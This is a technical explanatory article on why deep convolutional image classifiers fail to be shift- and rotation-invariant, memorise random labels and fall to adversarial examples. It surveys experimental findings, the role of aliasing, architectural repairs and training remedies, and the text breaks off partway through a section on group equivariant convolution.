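# Invariance, memorisation and adversarial vulnerability in deep convolutional networks

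## Convolutional networks and the three findings

A convolutional neural network is a function that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of the early 1980s inspired the design, and Yann LeCun and others developed the modern form at the end of that decade. "Deep" networks have many layers of computation. InceptionResNetV2, a well-known image classifier, has 134. These networks label photographs very well, but they also behave in several ways that most people would not expect from a good classifier. Some mathematicians take this as evidence that the field lacks a theory.

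### From image to label

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is much larger, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks usually process these at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

The smallest working part of a network is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a constant b (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function ρ:

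output = ρ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − b).

The usual choice for ρ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ρ(z) = max{0, z}, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A nonlinear step is essential because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer uses far fewer weights, because each neuron takes its input only from a small patch and the neurons at all positions share one set of weights, called the filter. Sliding the filter across the image produces a feature map, in which the number at each position measures how strongly the filter's pattern occurs there.

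A filter that subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour detects edges. If the input is the row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, a bright bar on a dark background, the filter outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0. ReLU then sets the −1 to zero, leaving a single 1 at the bar's left edge. Real layers apply many filters in parallel, and later layers apply theirs to the feature maps of earlier ones, so the patterns they detect can become more complex with depth.

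Between convolutions, networks shrink their feature maps. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, often 2 by 2, and average pooling keeps the mean. Subsampling keeps every s-th value. A convolution with stride s has the same effect, since it computes the filter's response only at every s-th position. In *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021) write convolution followed by pooling as a map from an image x to p(x ∗ κ₁), …, p(x ∗ κ_C), where ∗ is convolution, κ₁ to κ_C are the filters and p is the pooling step.

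At the end, many networks apply global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean. A linear layer turns these means into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

### Training and testing

Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them on a set of images with known labels. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on each image. The common choice for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the m training images,

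L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights and biases. Gradient descent computes the slope of L with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), over and over. Computing the slope on all images at once is too slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch. This is stochastic gradient descent.

The training error is the share of training images that the network misclassifies. Users care about the test error, which is the same share for images not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It correctly classified 100% of the training images and 89.05% of the test images, a gap of about 11 percentage points.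 The network has 1,649,402 adjustable parameters, about 33 for every training image. A classical statistician would expect a model with so many parameters to do much worse on new data.

Two common practices, weight decay and data augmentation, affect the gap between training and test accuracy. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops, which show the same object at different positions and sizes. When Zhang and colleagues turned off random cropping but kept weight decay, test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 86.03%.

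### Invariance, stability and the size of a change

A classifier should still recognise a cat when the cat moves to the left of the image. This property is called invariance. If T_c shifts an image by c pixels, a function Φ is invariant when Φ(T_c x) = Φ(x). It is equivariant when Φ(T_c x) = T_c Φ(x), so the output shifts along with the input. Convolution is equivariant. If the bright bar above moves one pixel to the right, the 1 that marks its edge also moves one place to the right. Averaging over the whole feature map then removes the position and leaves an invariant number. Fukushima expected the neocognitron to have this invariance.

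However, invariance alone is easy to achieve. A function that gives every image the same output is perfectly invariant but useless. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) lists subtler failures. Global averaging can discard information the classifier needs. The magnitudes of an image's Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) do not change when the image is shifted, but they can change a great deal when it is slightly stretched.

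That stretching is a deformation, which moves the pixels by a smoothly varying displacement τ(u) and turns the image x(u) into x(u − τ(u)). If τ is the same everywhere, the deformation is a shift. A representation is stable to deformation if a small τ changes it by an amount proportional to τ's size. Stability is a weaker requirement than invariance, which would be too strong because a large enough deformation turns a 1 into a 7.

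"Small" needs a definition for changes to pixel values as well. Let δ be the list of differences between the original image and the altered one, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Two measures dominate the literature:

- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is ordinary straight-line distance.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale used to store colour values. If all 3,072 values in an image change by that much, the ℓ2 length is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Flipping a single value from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 length of only 1, although the change is far more conspicuous at that spot. On a 224-by-224 image, the same ℓ∞ limit allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 12.2.

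A barely visible shift can be a large change in either norm. In an image of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the pattern by one pixel flips every value, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 55 for an image of CIFAR-10's size. A guarantee that covers only small pixel changes therefore offers little protection against small shifts.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If it is K, then ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, so ten layers that each have a constant of 2 can together magnify a difference by at most 1,024 times. The network's true constant may be far below this bound.

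### The findings

In practice, convolutional networks are not reliably invariant to shifts, though they were designed to be. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving or rescaling a photograph by one pixel changed the predicted class in up to about 30% of cases, depending on the network and on how they placed the image in the frame. Small rotations can also change the prediction. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows the same problem in two newer, widely used large image models, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which give inconsistent answers under shifts too small to notice.

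Standard networks can also memorise random labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, the networks still learned the training set perfectly or almost perfectly.

Finally, slight, deliberate changes to an input can make the network misclassify it. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes stickers on a traffic sign that lead an autonomous vehicle to make a wrong decision.

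The random-label result describes a capacity of the network, though people often list it with the other findings as a failure. It does not cause the network to misclassify real photographs, and a network that learns random labels has done exactly what it was trained to do. The result is a problem for theory because the same architecture and optimiser generalise well from true labels and not at all from random ones, so the architecture and optimiser alone cannot explain why the network generalises when it does.

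The other two findings both concern errors on recognisable images, but the errors arise differently. An attacker searches for the perturbation that most disrupts the network's classification of a particular image. Azulay and Weiss applied a fixed one-pixel change, without searching for a damaging one, and counted how often the network gave a different answer.

### The claim that theory is missing

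Kutyniok's survey, based on her lecture at the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, contains the strongest version of the claim. She writes that "a comprehensive theoretical foundation is completely lacking" and lists the consequences: a slow search for suitable architectures, training by trial and error, no error bounds for the finished network, and adversarial examples. She thinks such robustness problems can be solved only with a profound mathematical approach. She also includes the question of why large networks do not overfit among seven key open problems. Her survey does not mention random labels, shifts or rotations, but Berner and colleagues, including Kutyniok, do. Under the heading "Do we need a new theory?" they discuss the random-label experiment and ask under which conditions trained networks become invariant to shifts, rotations and small deformations.

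Theoretical computer scientists Chawla, Nelson and colleagues (2021) similarly state in *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020* that classical theory cannot explain why such complex prediction rules work so well, and that understanding them will be crucial for overcoming their drawbacks, including their lack of robustness.

Kutyniok supports her case with Ali Rahimi's December 2017 talk at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi, then at Google, was accepting an award he and Benjamin Recht had won for an older paper, and he said that machine learning had become "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains the comparison: the field increasingly relies on tricks that work well but are poorly understood.

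The talk supports a mathematical programme less than Kutyniok's use of it suggests. Days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult and that by rigour they chiefly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run. Their examples of poorly understood practice were batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and the instability of gradient descent. Recht also co-wrote the random-label paper, which is a good example of the simple experiments they were asking for.

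In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the charge was dangerous, because the demand for guarantees had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years even though they worked. LeCun conceded that theory had not caught up with practice, but he disagreed about how much that matters.

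More than eight years later, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) made the same concession with more optimism. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they write that understanding "remains primitive" but see a theory taking shape that predicts coarse statistics of training and performance. They favour accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. Adversarial examples are worst cases by construction, so a theory that predicts the average case well might still not explain them.

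The claim also combines two ideas that need separate evidence. The first is that nobody can explain the findings. The second is that this lack of explanation causes the failures, so an explanation would end them. But understanding a failure doesn't always make it easy to fix, just as an engineer may understand why a bridge sways and still have no cheap way to stop it.

### Rival readings

Some of the findings may follow from facts known long before deep learning. Azulay and Weiss trace the sensitivity to shifts partly to the sampling theorem, which says how densely one must sample a signal to preserve its detail. Subsampling more coarsely than that causes a distortion called aliasing. In the edge detector example above, a stride of 2 keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, so the 1 that marks the bar's edge survives. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the 1 lands in the fourth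 place, and the stride discards it.

High dimension may explain adversarial examples in a similar way. Thousands of individually invisible changes can add up to a large distance, as the arithmetic of norms showed, and perhaps to a large change in a score.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that memorisation is not mysterious. He reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, a classical statistical method that also fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. He argues that the mathematics explaining this is decades old, so on his account theorists already had the right tools but used the wrong ones.

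Others look to the data and the training goal. The loss L(θ) counts errors only on the training images, which include shifted or perturbed images only if augmentation adds them. Azulay and Weiss argue that augmentation teaches invariance only for images much like those in the training set, which is itself a biased sample. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that standard networks, though not invariant by design, can learn translation invariance when the training data contain that regularity, and can lose it after further training on more complex data. Wilson notes that vision transformers, which lack the built-in constraint of shift equivariance, can end up more equivariant after training than convolutional networks, because aliasing disrupts equivariance in the latter.

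These readings imply different remedies. If aliasing causes the trouble with shifts, better filtering before each subsampling step should fix it without new data. If biased data are the cause, more varied training images should fix it. Azulay and Weiss considered both remedies and judged them partial at best. If a single gap in theory lay behind all three findings, progress on one should help with the others.

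## Why shifting an image by one pixel can change the answer

### How often one pixel matters

Azulay and Weiss tested six ready-trained networks from two popular software packages, Keras and PyTorch. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images, made two versions of each that differed by one pixel of position or size, and counted how often the top class changed. They made the pairs in four ways:

- **Crop.** Cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to fit the network. Then move the square one pixel diagonally and cut again.
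- **Black border.** Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels and place it somewhere in a black 224-by-224 frame. Then move it by one pixel.
- **Filled border.** Do the same, but fill the black area with colours from nearby pixels.
- **Rescaling.** Leave the small photograph where it is and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

People cannot see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs. The rates near 30% come from the protocols that embed a small photograph in a larger frame, and crops give much lower rates. PyTorch's ResNet50 changed its answer on 6.1% of crops and 20% of black-bordered images, while the Keras version changed its answer on 14% and 29%.

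A changed answer might mean little if two classes were almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. With a black border, it changed by about 9 percentage points on average for both versions of ResNet50.

The networks' answers change less often on crops because crops resemble the training data. The networks were trained on random crops, in which objects are usually large, while the embedding protocols shrink objects well below that size. To check this explanation, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph. At about 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift changed the answer roughly 10% of the time, and at 100 pixels the rate for the more modern networks was about 30%. The crop results of 5% to 14% are therefore a better guide to ordinary images, since the 30% figure comes from images with unusually small objects.

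### Where the invariance is lost

A convolutional network that never subsamples and ends in global average pooling is invariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image's edges. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network of this kind on CIFAR-10. Its answers stayed the same under every shift, even for image sizes not used in training, and its accuracy of about 80% matched that of a similar network with subsampling.

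Subsampling breaks the invariance because it keeps only the values at fixed positions. Richard Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives a small example. Max pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in blocks of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one pixel, with the value that leaves one end re-entering at the other, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the average output doubles from 0.5 to 1.

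Max pooling combines two operations. The first takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This row shifts with the input, so this step doesn't cause the problem. The second keeps every other value, and which half it keeps depends on the shift.

Exact invariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the stride. Strides multiply from layer to layer, so each added layer with stride 2 doubles the required multiple. InceptionResNetV2 has a total stride of 60, so its answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Only 1 in 60² = 3,600 shifts meets this condition.

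In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced the fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16, which depend on absolute position, with global average pooling. This cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining sensitivity rose and fell periodically with the size of the shift, because the pooling windows realign whenever the shift is a multiple of their size.

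A network can subsample without losing invariance if its feature maps are smooth enough. The sampling theorem of Nyquist and Shannon gives the condition: the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. The samples then determine the whole signal, and its value at any position x is a weighted sum of the samples at positions xᵢ,

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Azulay and Weiss add up both sides over all positions:

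Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

K is a constant, so the total over the samples is a fixed fraction of the total over the full map. A shift changes neither total, but it may change individual samples a great deal. Feature maps that meet this condition are called "shiftable".

A detector that responds only when an object part is exactly at its centre produces an isolated spike, which contains high frequencies and so fails the condition. Invariance decreases with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones.

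### Why blurring is only a partial cure

Engineers normally prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before they subsample it. In Zhang's example, the blur replaces each value in the intermediate row with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours (weights ¼, ½, ¼). Subsampling then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original position and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The values still differ, but both rows now average 0.75.

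Blurring before subsampling would be enough in a linear system, but Azulay and Weiss use a row of seven values to show why it is not enough in a neural network. They start with a single spike, blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every other value and apply a ReLU with a bias of 5.

| Step | Spike in third place | Spike in fourth place | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
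| Blurred | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Subsampled | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| After ReLU | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 0 |

The totals agree after subsampling because alternate weights of the blur add up to the same number: 1 + 6 + 1 = 4 + 4. The ReLU then treats the two rows differently. A 6 clears the threshold and a 4 does not, so the feature is present in one case and absent in the other. (Azulay and Weiss print 6 in the last row, because they let the value through without subtracting the bias. The totals differ either way.)

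More blurring cannot guarantee that a one-pixel shift leaves the answer unchanged. Even after an ideal filter, samples from the original and shifted images differ, so a threshold can separate them. Whether it does depends on the weights and biases the network learns.

### What training on shifted images achieves

Azulay and Weiss tested networks trained on randomly placed crops, so the networks could in principle have learned invariance from the data. Zhang found that a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images gave two random shifts of the same image the same class 88.1% of the time. Training with shifted images raised this to 96.6%.

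The training images are a narrow sample, because photographers centre their subjects and fill the frame with them. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all were centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit such pictures perfectly without learning to classify a small terrier in a corner of the image.

They tested this idea by scoring each test image on its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using ResNet50 features. For the most typical images, one-pixel shifts almost never changed the answer. For the least typical, they changed it nearly 30% of the time. Every image in this test used the crop protocol, so the artificial borders can't be the cause. Part of the effect may come from the network's lower confidence on unusual images, since confidence also predicted stability, though less strongly.

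Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a similar limit by turning CIFAR-10's test images upside down. A network trained on shifted images gave consistent answers 97.8% of the time on upright images, but only 84.9% of the time on upside-down ones. For a network with blurring, consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2%.

Learned invariance can extend to unfamiliar objects. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks to recognise small objects at one position on a black canvas, then tested them on the same objects at other positions. Without pretraining, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than chance at the new positions. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did much better, even on handwritten digits and Japanese characters, which don't resemble ImageNet photographs.

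This does not contradict Azulay and Weiss, because Biscione and Bowers measured average accuracy after large displacements. A network can recognise most objects anywhere on a canvas and still change its answer for some one-pixel shifts. Further training can also weaken learned invariance. One network had learned to recognise objects at all positions with at least 95% accuracy, but its accuracy dropped to 79.6% after further training with the same objects at a single position.

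### Repairs and their costs

Removing subsampling altogether requires too much computation for large images. Zhang estimates that this would multiply the computation in successive blocks of a VGG network by 4, 16, 64 and 256. Practical fixes keep subsampling but change how it works.

Zhang's method splits each pooling or strided layer into two steps and blurs between them. Accuracy rose in all the ImageNet networks he tested, although he had expected it to fall because blurring discards detail. The gain in stability was modest. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this blurring on small photographs embedded in larger images, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of answers.

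Chaman and Dokmanić instead avoid using a fixed grid. With a stride of 2, an image can be sampled on four possible grids, and a one-pixel shift only changes which values fall on which grid. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the grid whose values have the largest ℓ2 norm. In the edge detector example, it would keep the 1 that marks the bar's edge whether the 1 fell in the third place or the fourth. The surviving values are identical, so a later ReLU cannot make them differ, and the network is invariant even before training.

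This guarantee covers whole-pixel circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, but camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) found in *Alias-Free Convnets* that a network with adaptive sampling gave the same answer after half-pixel shifts 93.2% of the time, barely more than the 92.0% for an unmodified network.

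Michaeli and colleagues designed a network that removes aliasing from every layer. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, which creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite sampling rate can prevent aliasing. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so they replaced the activation function with a quadratic, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns. Each activation layer resamples its input on a finer grid, applies the quadratic, filters out the new high frequencies and returns to the original grid. They proved that the network is invariant to circular shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel if fractional shifts use ideal interpolation. They attribute most of the network's loss of accuracy to a change they had to make in the normalisation layers. They also cite evidence that invariance to circular shifts can make networks more vulnerable to adversarial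 attacks.

In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) extended the approach to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. Standard attention is not equivariant to shifts smaller than a patch. They started from XCiT, a transformer that computes its attention weights by comparing feature channels instead of patches. Each comparison multiplies two channels position by position and adds the products. A shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same.

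Alias-free sampling made the smallest version much more stable without reducing its accuracy. The share of images it classified correctly under every shift of up to three pixels in each direction, in half-pixel steps, rose from 52.9% to 69.5%. Its invariance is only approximate because Michaeli and Soudry filtered the output of a standard activation instead of using a polynomial one, which lowered accuracy too much.

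The table below gives ImageNet results before and after each repair. The networks and shift sizes differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Repair | Proven invariance | Same answer after a random whole-pixel shift | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring (ResNet50) | None | 89.2% → 91.3% | 76.2% → 77.0% | Up to 12% more running time, measured on VGG13 |
| Adaptive sampling (ResNet-18) | Whole-pixel circular shifts | 80.4% → 100% | 64.9% → 67.1% | Training time 84 → 93 hours, measured on ConvNeXt |
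| Alias-free convolutional network (ConvNeXt) | All circular shifts | 94.8% → 100% | 82.1% → 81.0% | Training time 84 → 418 hours |
| Alias-free transformer (XCiT-Nano) | None for the full network | 83.7% → 99.2% | 70.4% → 70.5% | Training time 69 → 487 hours, measured on the larger XCiT-Small |

### Camera movement and recent models

When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves one side of the frame and new material enters on the other. Proofs about circular shifts do not cover this, because in a circular shift the pixels that leave one side reappear on the other. No proof could cover every camera movement, since the object itself may leave the frame.

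The repairs still make networks less sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* tests networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by moving the crop window while keeping the object fully in view. An attacker choosing the worst one-pixel shift for each image could change the predicted label for 10.2% of images with an ordinary ConvNeXt and 2.7% with the alias-free version.

The same paper proposes a repair that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible smaller crop of the image, and the network classifies only the crop with the highest score. If the frame moves by a pixel, the same crop usually wins again, unless it lay at the edge. For an image n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and moves of up to Δ pixels, the probability that an attacker can change the answer is at most

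1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

With n = 256, k = 150 and Δ = 1, the bound is about 7%. It assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to lie anywhere, and it weakens quickly for larger shifts. In practice, a worst-case one-pixel shift could change 6.6% of DINOv2's labels without the method and 1.2% with it, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

Very large training sets have not removed the problem. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 2.4% of images and OpenCLIP's for 5.6%, about the same as the 5.5% for the much older ResNet50. The paper's figure of about 40% is how often the worst one-pixel shift changed which of 1,300 pictures of the same class the model represented as most similar to the image. That figure matters for image search but overstates the risk for classification.

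Models that answer questions about images are also sensitive to shifts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images horizontally by up to 16 pixels in steps of four, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. At least one of these shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. On average, a single shift changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. In one example, another model was asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and a two-pixel shift changed its answer from "yes" to "no".

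*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar rate of 16–17% for the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B. These percentages are not directly comparable with the one-pixel results, because the models had several chances to fail on each image and the shifts were larger. The test used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

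## Rotated images and networks with rotation built in

Convolution gives a network some protection against shifts, although subsampling weakens it. It gives none against rotation, because a convolutional layer applies each filter at every position but never rotates it. A filter that detects the left edge of an upright bright bar does not respond to that edge once the bar lies flat. A network can learn several rotated copies of a filter from its training data, but the architecture does not require it to.

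### The worst of 775 small movements

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much small rotations and shifts together can reduce a network's accuracy. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size in each direction, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on 299-by-299 ImageNet images. For each test image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The share of images that the network classified correctly in every version is its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

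Under the worst combination of rotation and shift, a standard network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.0% to 31.4% on ImageNet. Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 24.7% of images correctly under the worst rotation alone, compared with 66.2% under the worst shift alone.

An attacker doesn't need to search the whole grid. One random combination cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 60.9%, and the worst of ten random combinations cut it to 20.1%. If each try had the same independent chance of success on every image, ten tries would have left less than 1% correct, so some images must be much harder to attack than others. Most images were misclassified on only a small part of the grid, but a sizeable minority were misclassified on a fifth of it or more.

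Rotating a square image cuts off its corners and leaves black wedges at the edges, which might have caused the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test on images with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view, using networks trained on such images. Robust accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

A grid can miss a harmful angle between its points, so these figures are upper estimates, and only a proof could cover every angle. The overestimate is probably small. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) used the same grid and checked some of its results with 7,500 combinations, which lowered accuracy only slightly.

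### Why following the gradient fails

Attackers who alter pixel values usually find damaging changes by gradient ascent: they compute how the loss depends on each pixel and repeatedly step uphill. The same method is available for rotations. A rotation by θ followed by a shift (δu, δv) moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Interpolating between pixels makes it possible to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rotation angle θ and the shifts δu and δv. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 gradient steps to increase the loss from a random start, which reduced accuracy to 62.7% on CIFAR-10 and 63.1% on ImageNet. A single random combination of rotation and shift reduces accuracy by about as much.

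They plotted the loss against angle and shift to find out why. The surface had many low peaks, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it also had large flat areas. An uphill search stops at the nearest peak, which is usually a low one. The angles that fooled a network did not form one continuous range, so it might misclassify an image at 8°, classify it correctly at 12° and misclassify it again at 20°.

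Pixel attacks search thousands of dimensions, and earlier experiments had found that these searches reach similarly high losses from different starting points. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that low peaks in the loss are a much greater obstacle when an attack has only three adjustable numbers. But having so few numbers also means an exhaustive search takes little computation. By contrast, trying five settings for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image would mean testing 5³⁰⁷² combinations.

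### What training recovers

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues also tried worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image at every step and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10: unchanged | One random move | Worst of 775 | ImageNet: unchanged | One random move | Worst of 775 |
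|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation removes the average-case problem, but two images in five are still misclassified for at least one combination. On ImageNet, it barely improves worst-case accuracy and lowers accuracy on unchanged images by ten percentage points. Worst-of-10 training does much better there. The best robust accuracies rose to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet when the network also classified several randomly moved copies of each test image and returned the most common answer.

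Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for changing the output when the image moves:

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′)).

Here x′ ranges over the moved versions of x, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With worst-of-10 search, the penalty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 77.5%. With a single random move per image, it reached 73.5%, compared with 58.3% for augmentation alone. Gradient search is a weak attack, but it was useful during training. Five steps per image gave the paper's best CIFAR-10 result with a penalty, 78.9%.

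They also proved that, with unlimited data, robustness to such movements need not reduce ordinary accuracy. The proof assumes that the correct label has the same probability for every moved version of an image, and that the model class contains every invariant function. It also relies on a group structure that pixel perturbations lack. Ordinary accuracy rose from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that naturally vary in tilt, but fell from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10.

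Another idea is to estimate the rotation and undo it before classifying. When Yang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was only 44.9%, because moving an image twice discards more of it. Accuracy rose to 83.1% when they subtracted the estimate from the attacker's movement and moved the original image once, so the estimates were good. A deployed system can't do this because it never has the original image.

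*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a version that doesn't require retraining the classifier. It uses large pretrained models such as CLIP to score candidate versions of the image and picks the most typical one. In a test with eight rotations 45° apart, accuracy was 72.1% with this method, 72% with augmentation, and 73.2% with both.

### Rotation in recent models

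Large pretrained models still depend on orientation. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a test of DINOv2 on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. The experimenters rotated each image by 90°, computed DINOv2's features, rotated the features back and passed them to a classifier trained on upright images. The score, where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct regions, would have stayed at 0.762 if the features had rotated exactly with the image, but it fell to 0.456. With a circular shift instead of a rotation, the score was 0.760.

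*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether models that answer questions about images can recognise rotations of 10° to 90°. Always answering "no" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 98.9% on photographs and 95.6% on sketches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.7% and 90.3%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.1% on photographs because it missed nearly every positive case. The test measures explicit judgements about rotation, so a high score doesn't show that a model's other answers stay correct when an image is rotated. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

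### Building in quarter turns

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended convolution from shifts to other transformations. A group is a set of transformations that contains the reverse of each one and the result of doing any two in succession. Whole-pixel shifts form a group, and adding rotations by 90°, 180° and 270° gives a larger group called p4.

1. **Rotate each filter.** Take an edge filter that computes right-hand value minus left-hand value. Turning it anticlockwise in steps of 90° gives three more filters: upper minus lower, left minus right, and lower minus upper. All four share one set of learned weights.
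2. **Stack the responses.** Slide all four across the image and apply ReLU. At the left edge of a bright bar, the four responses are 1, 0, 0, 0. If the image turns 90° anticlockwise, the bright side is now on top, and the responses at the matching point are 0, 1, 0, 0. The feature map turns with the image, and the responses also move one place along the stack.
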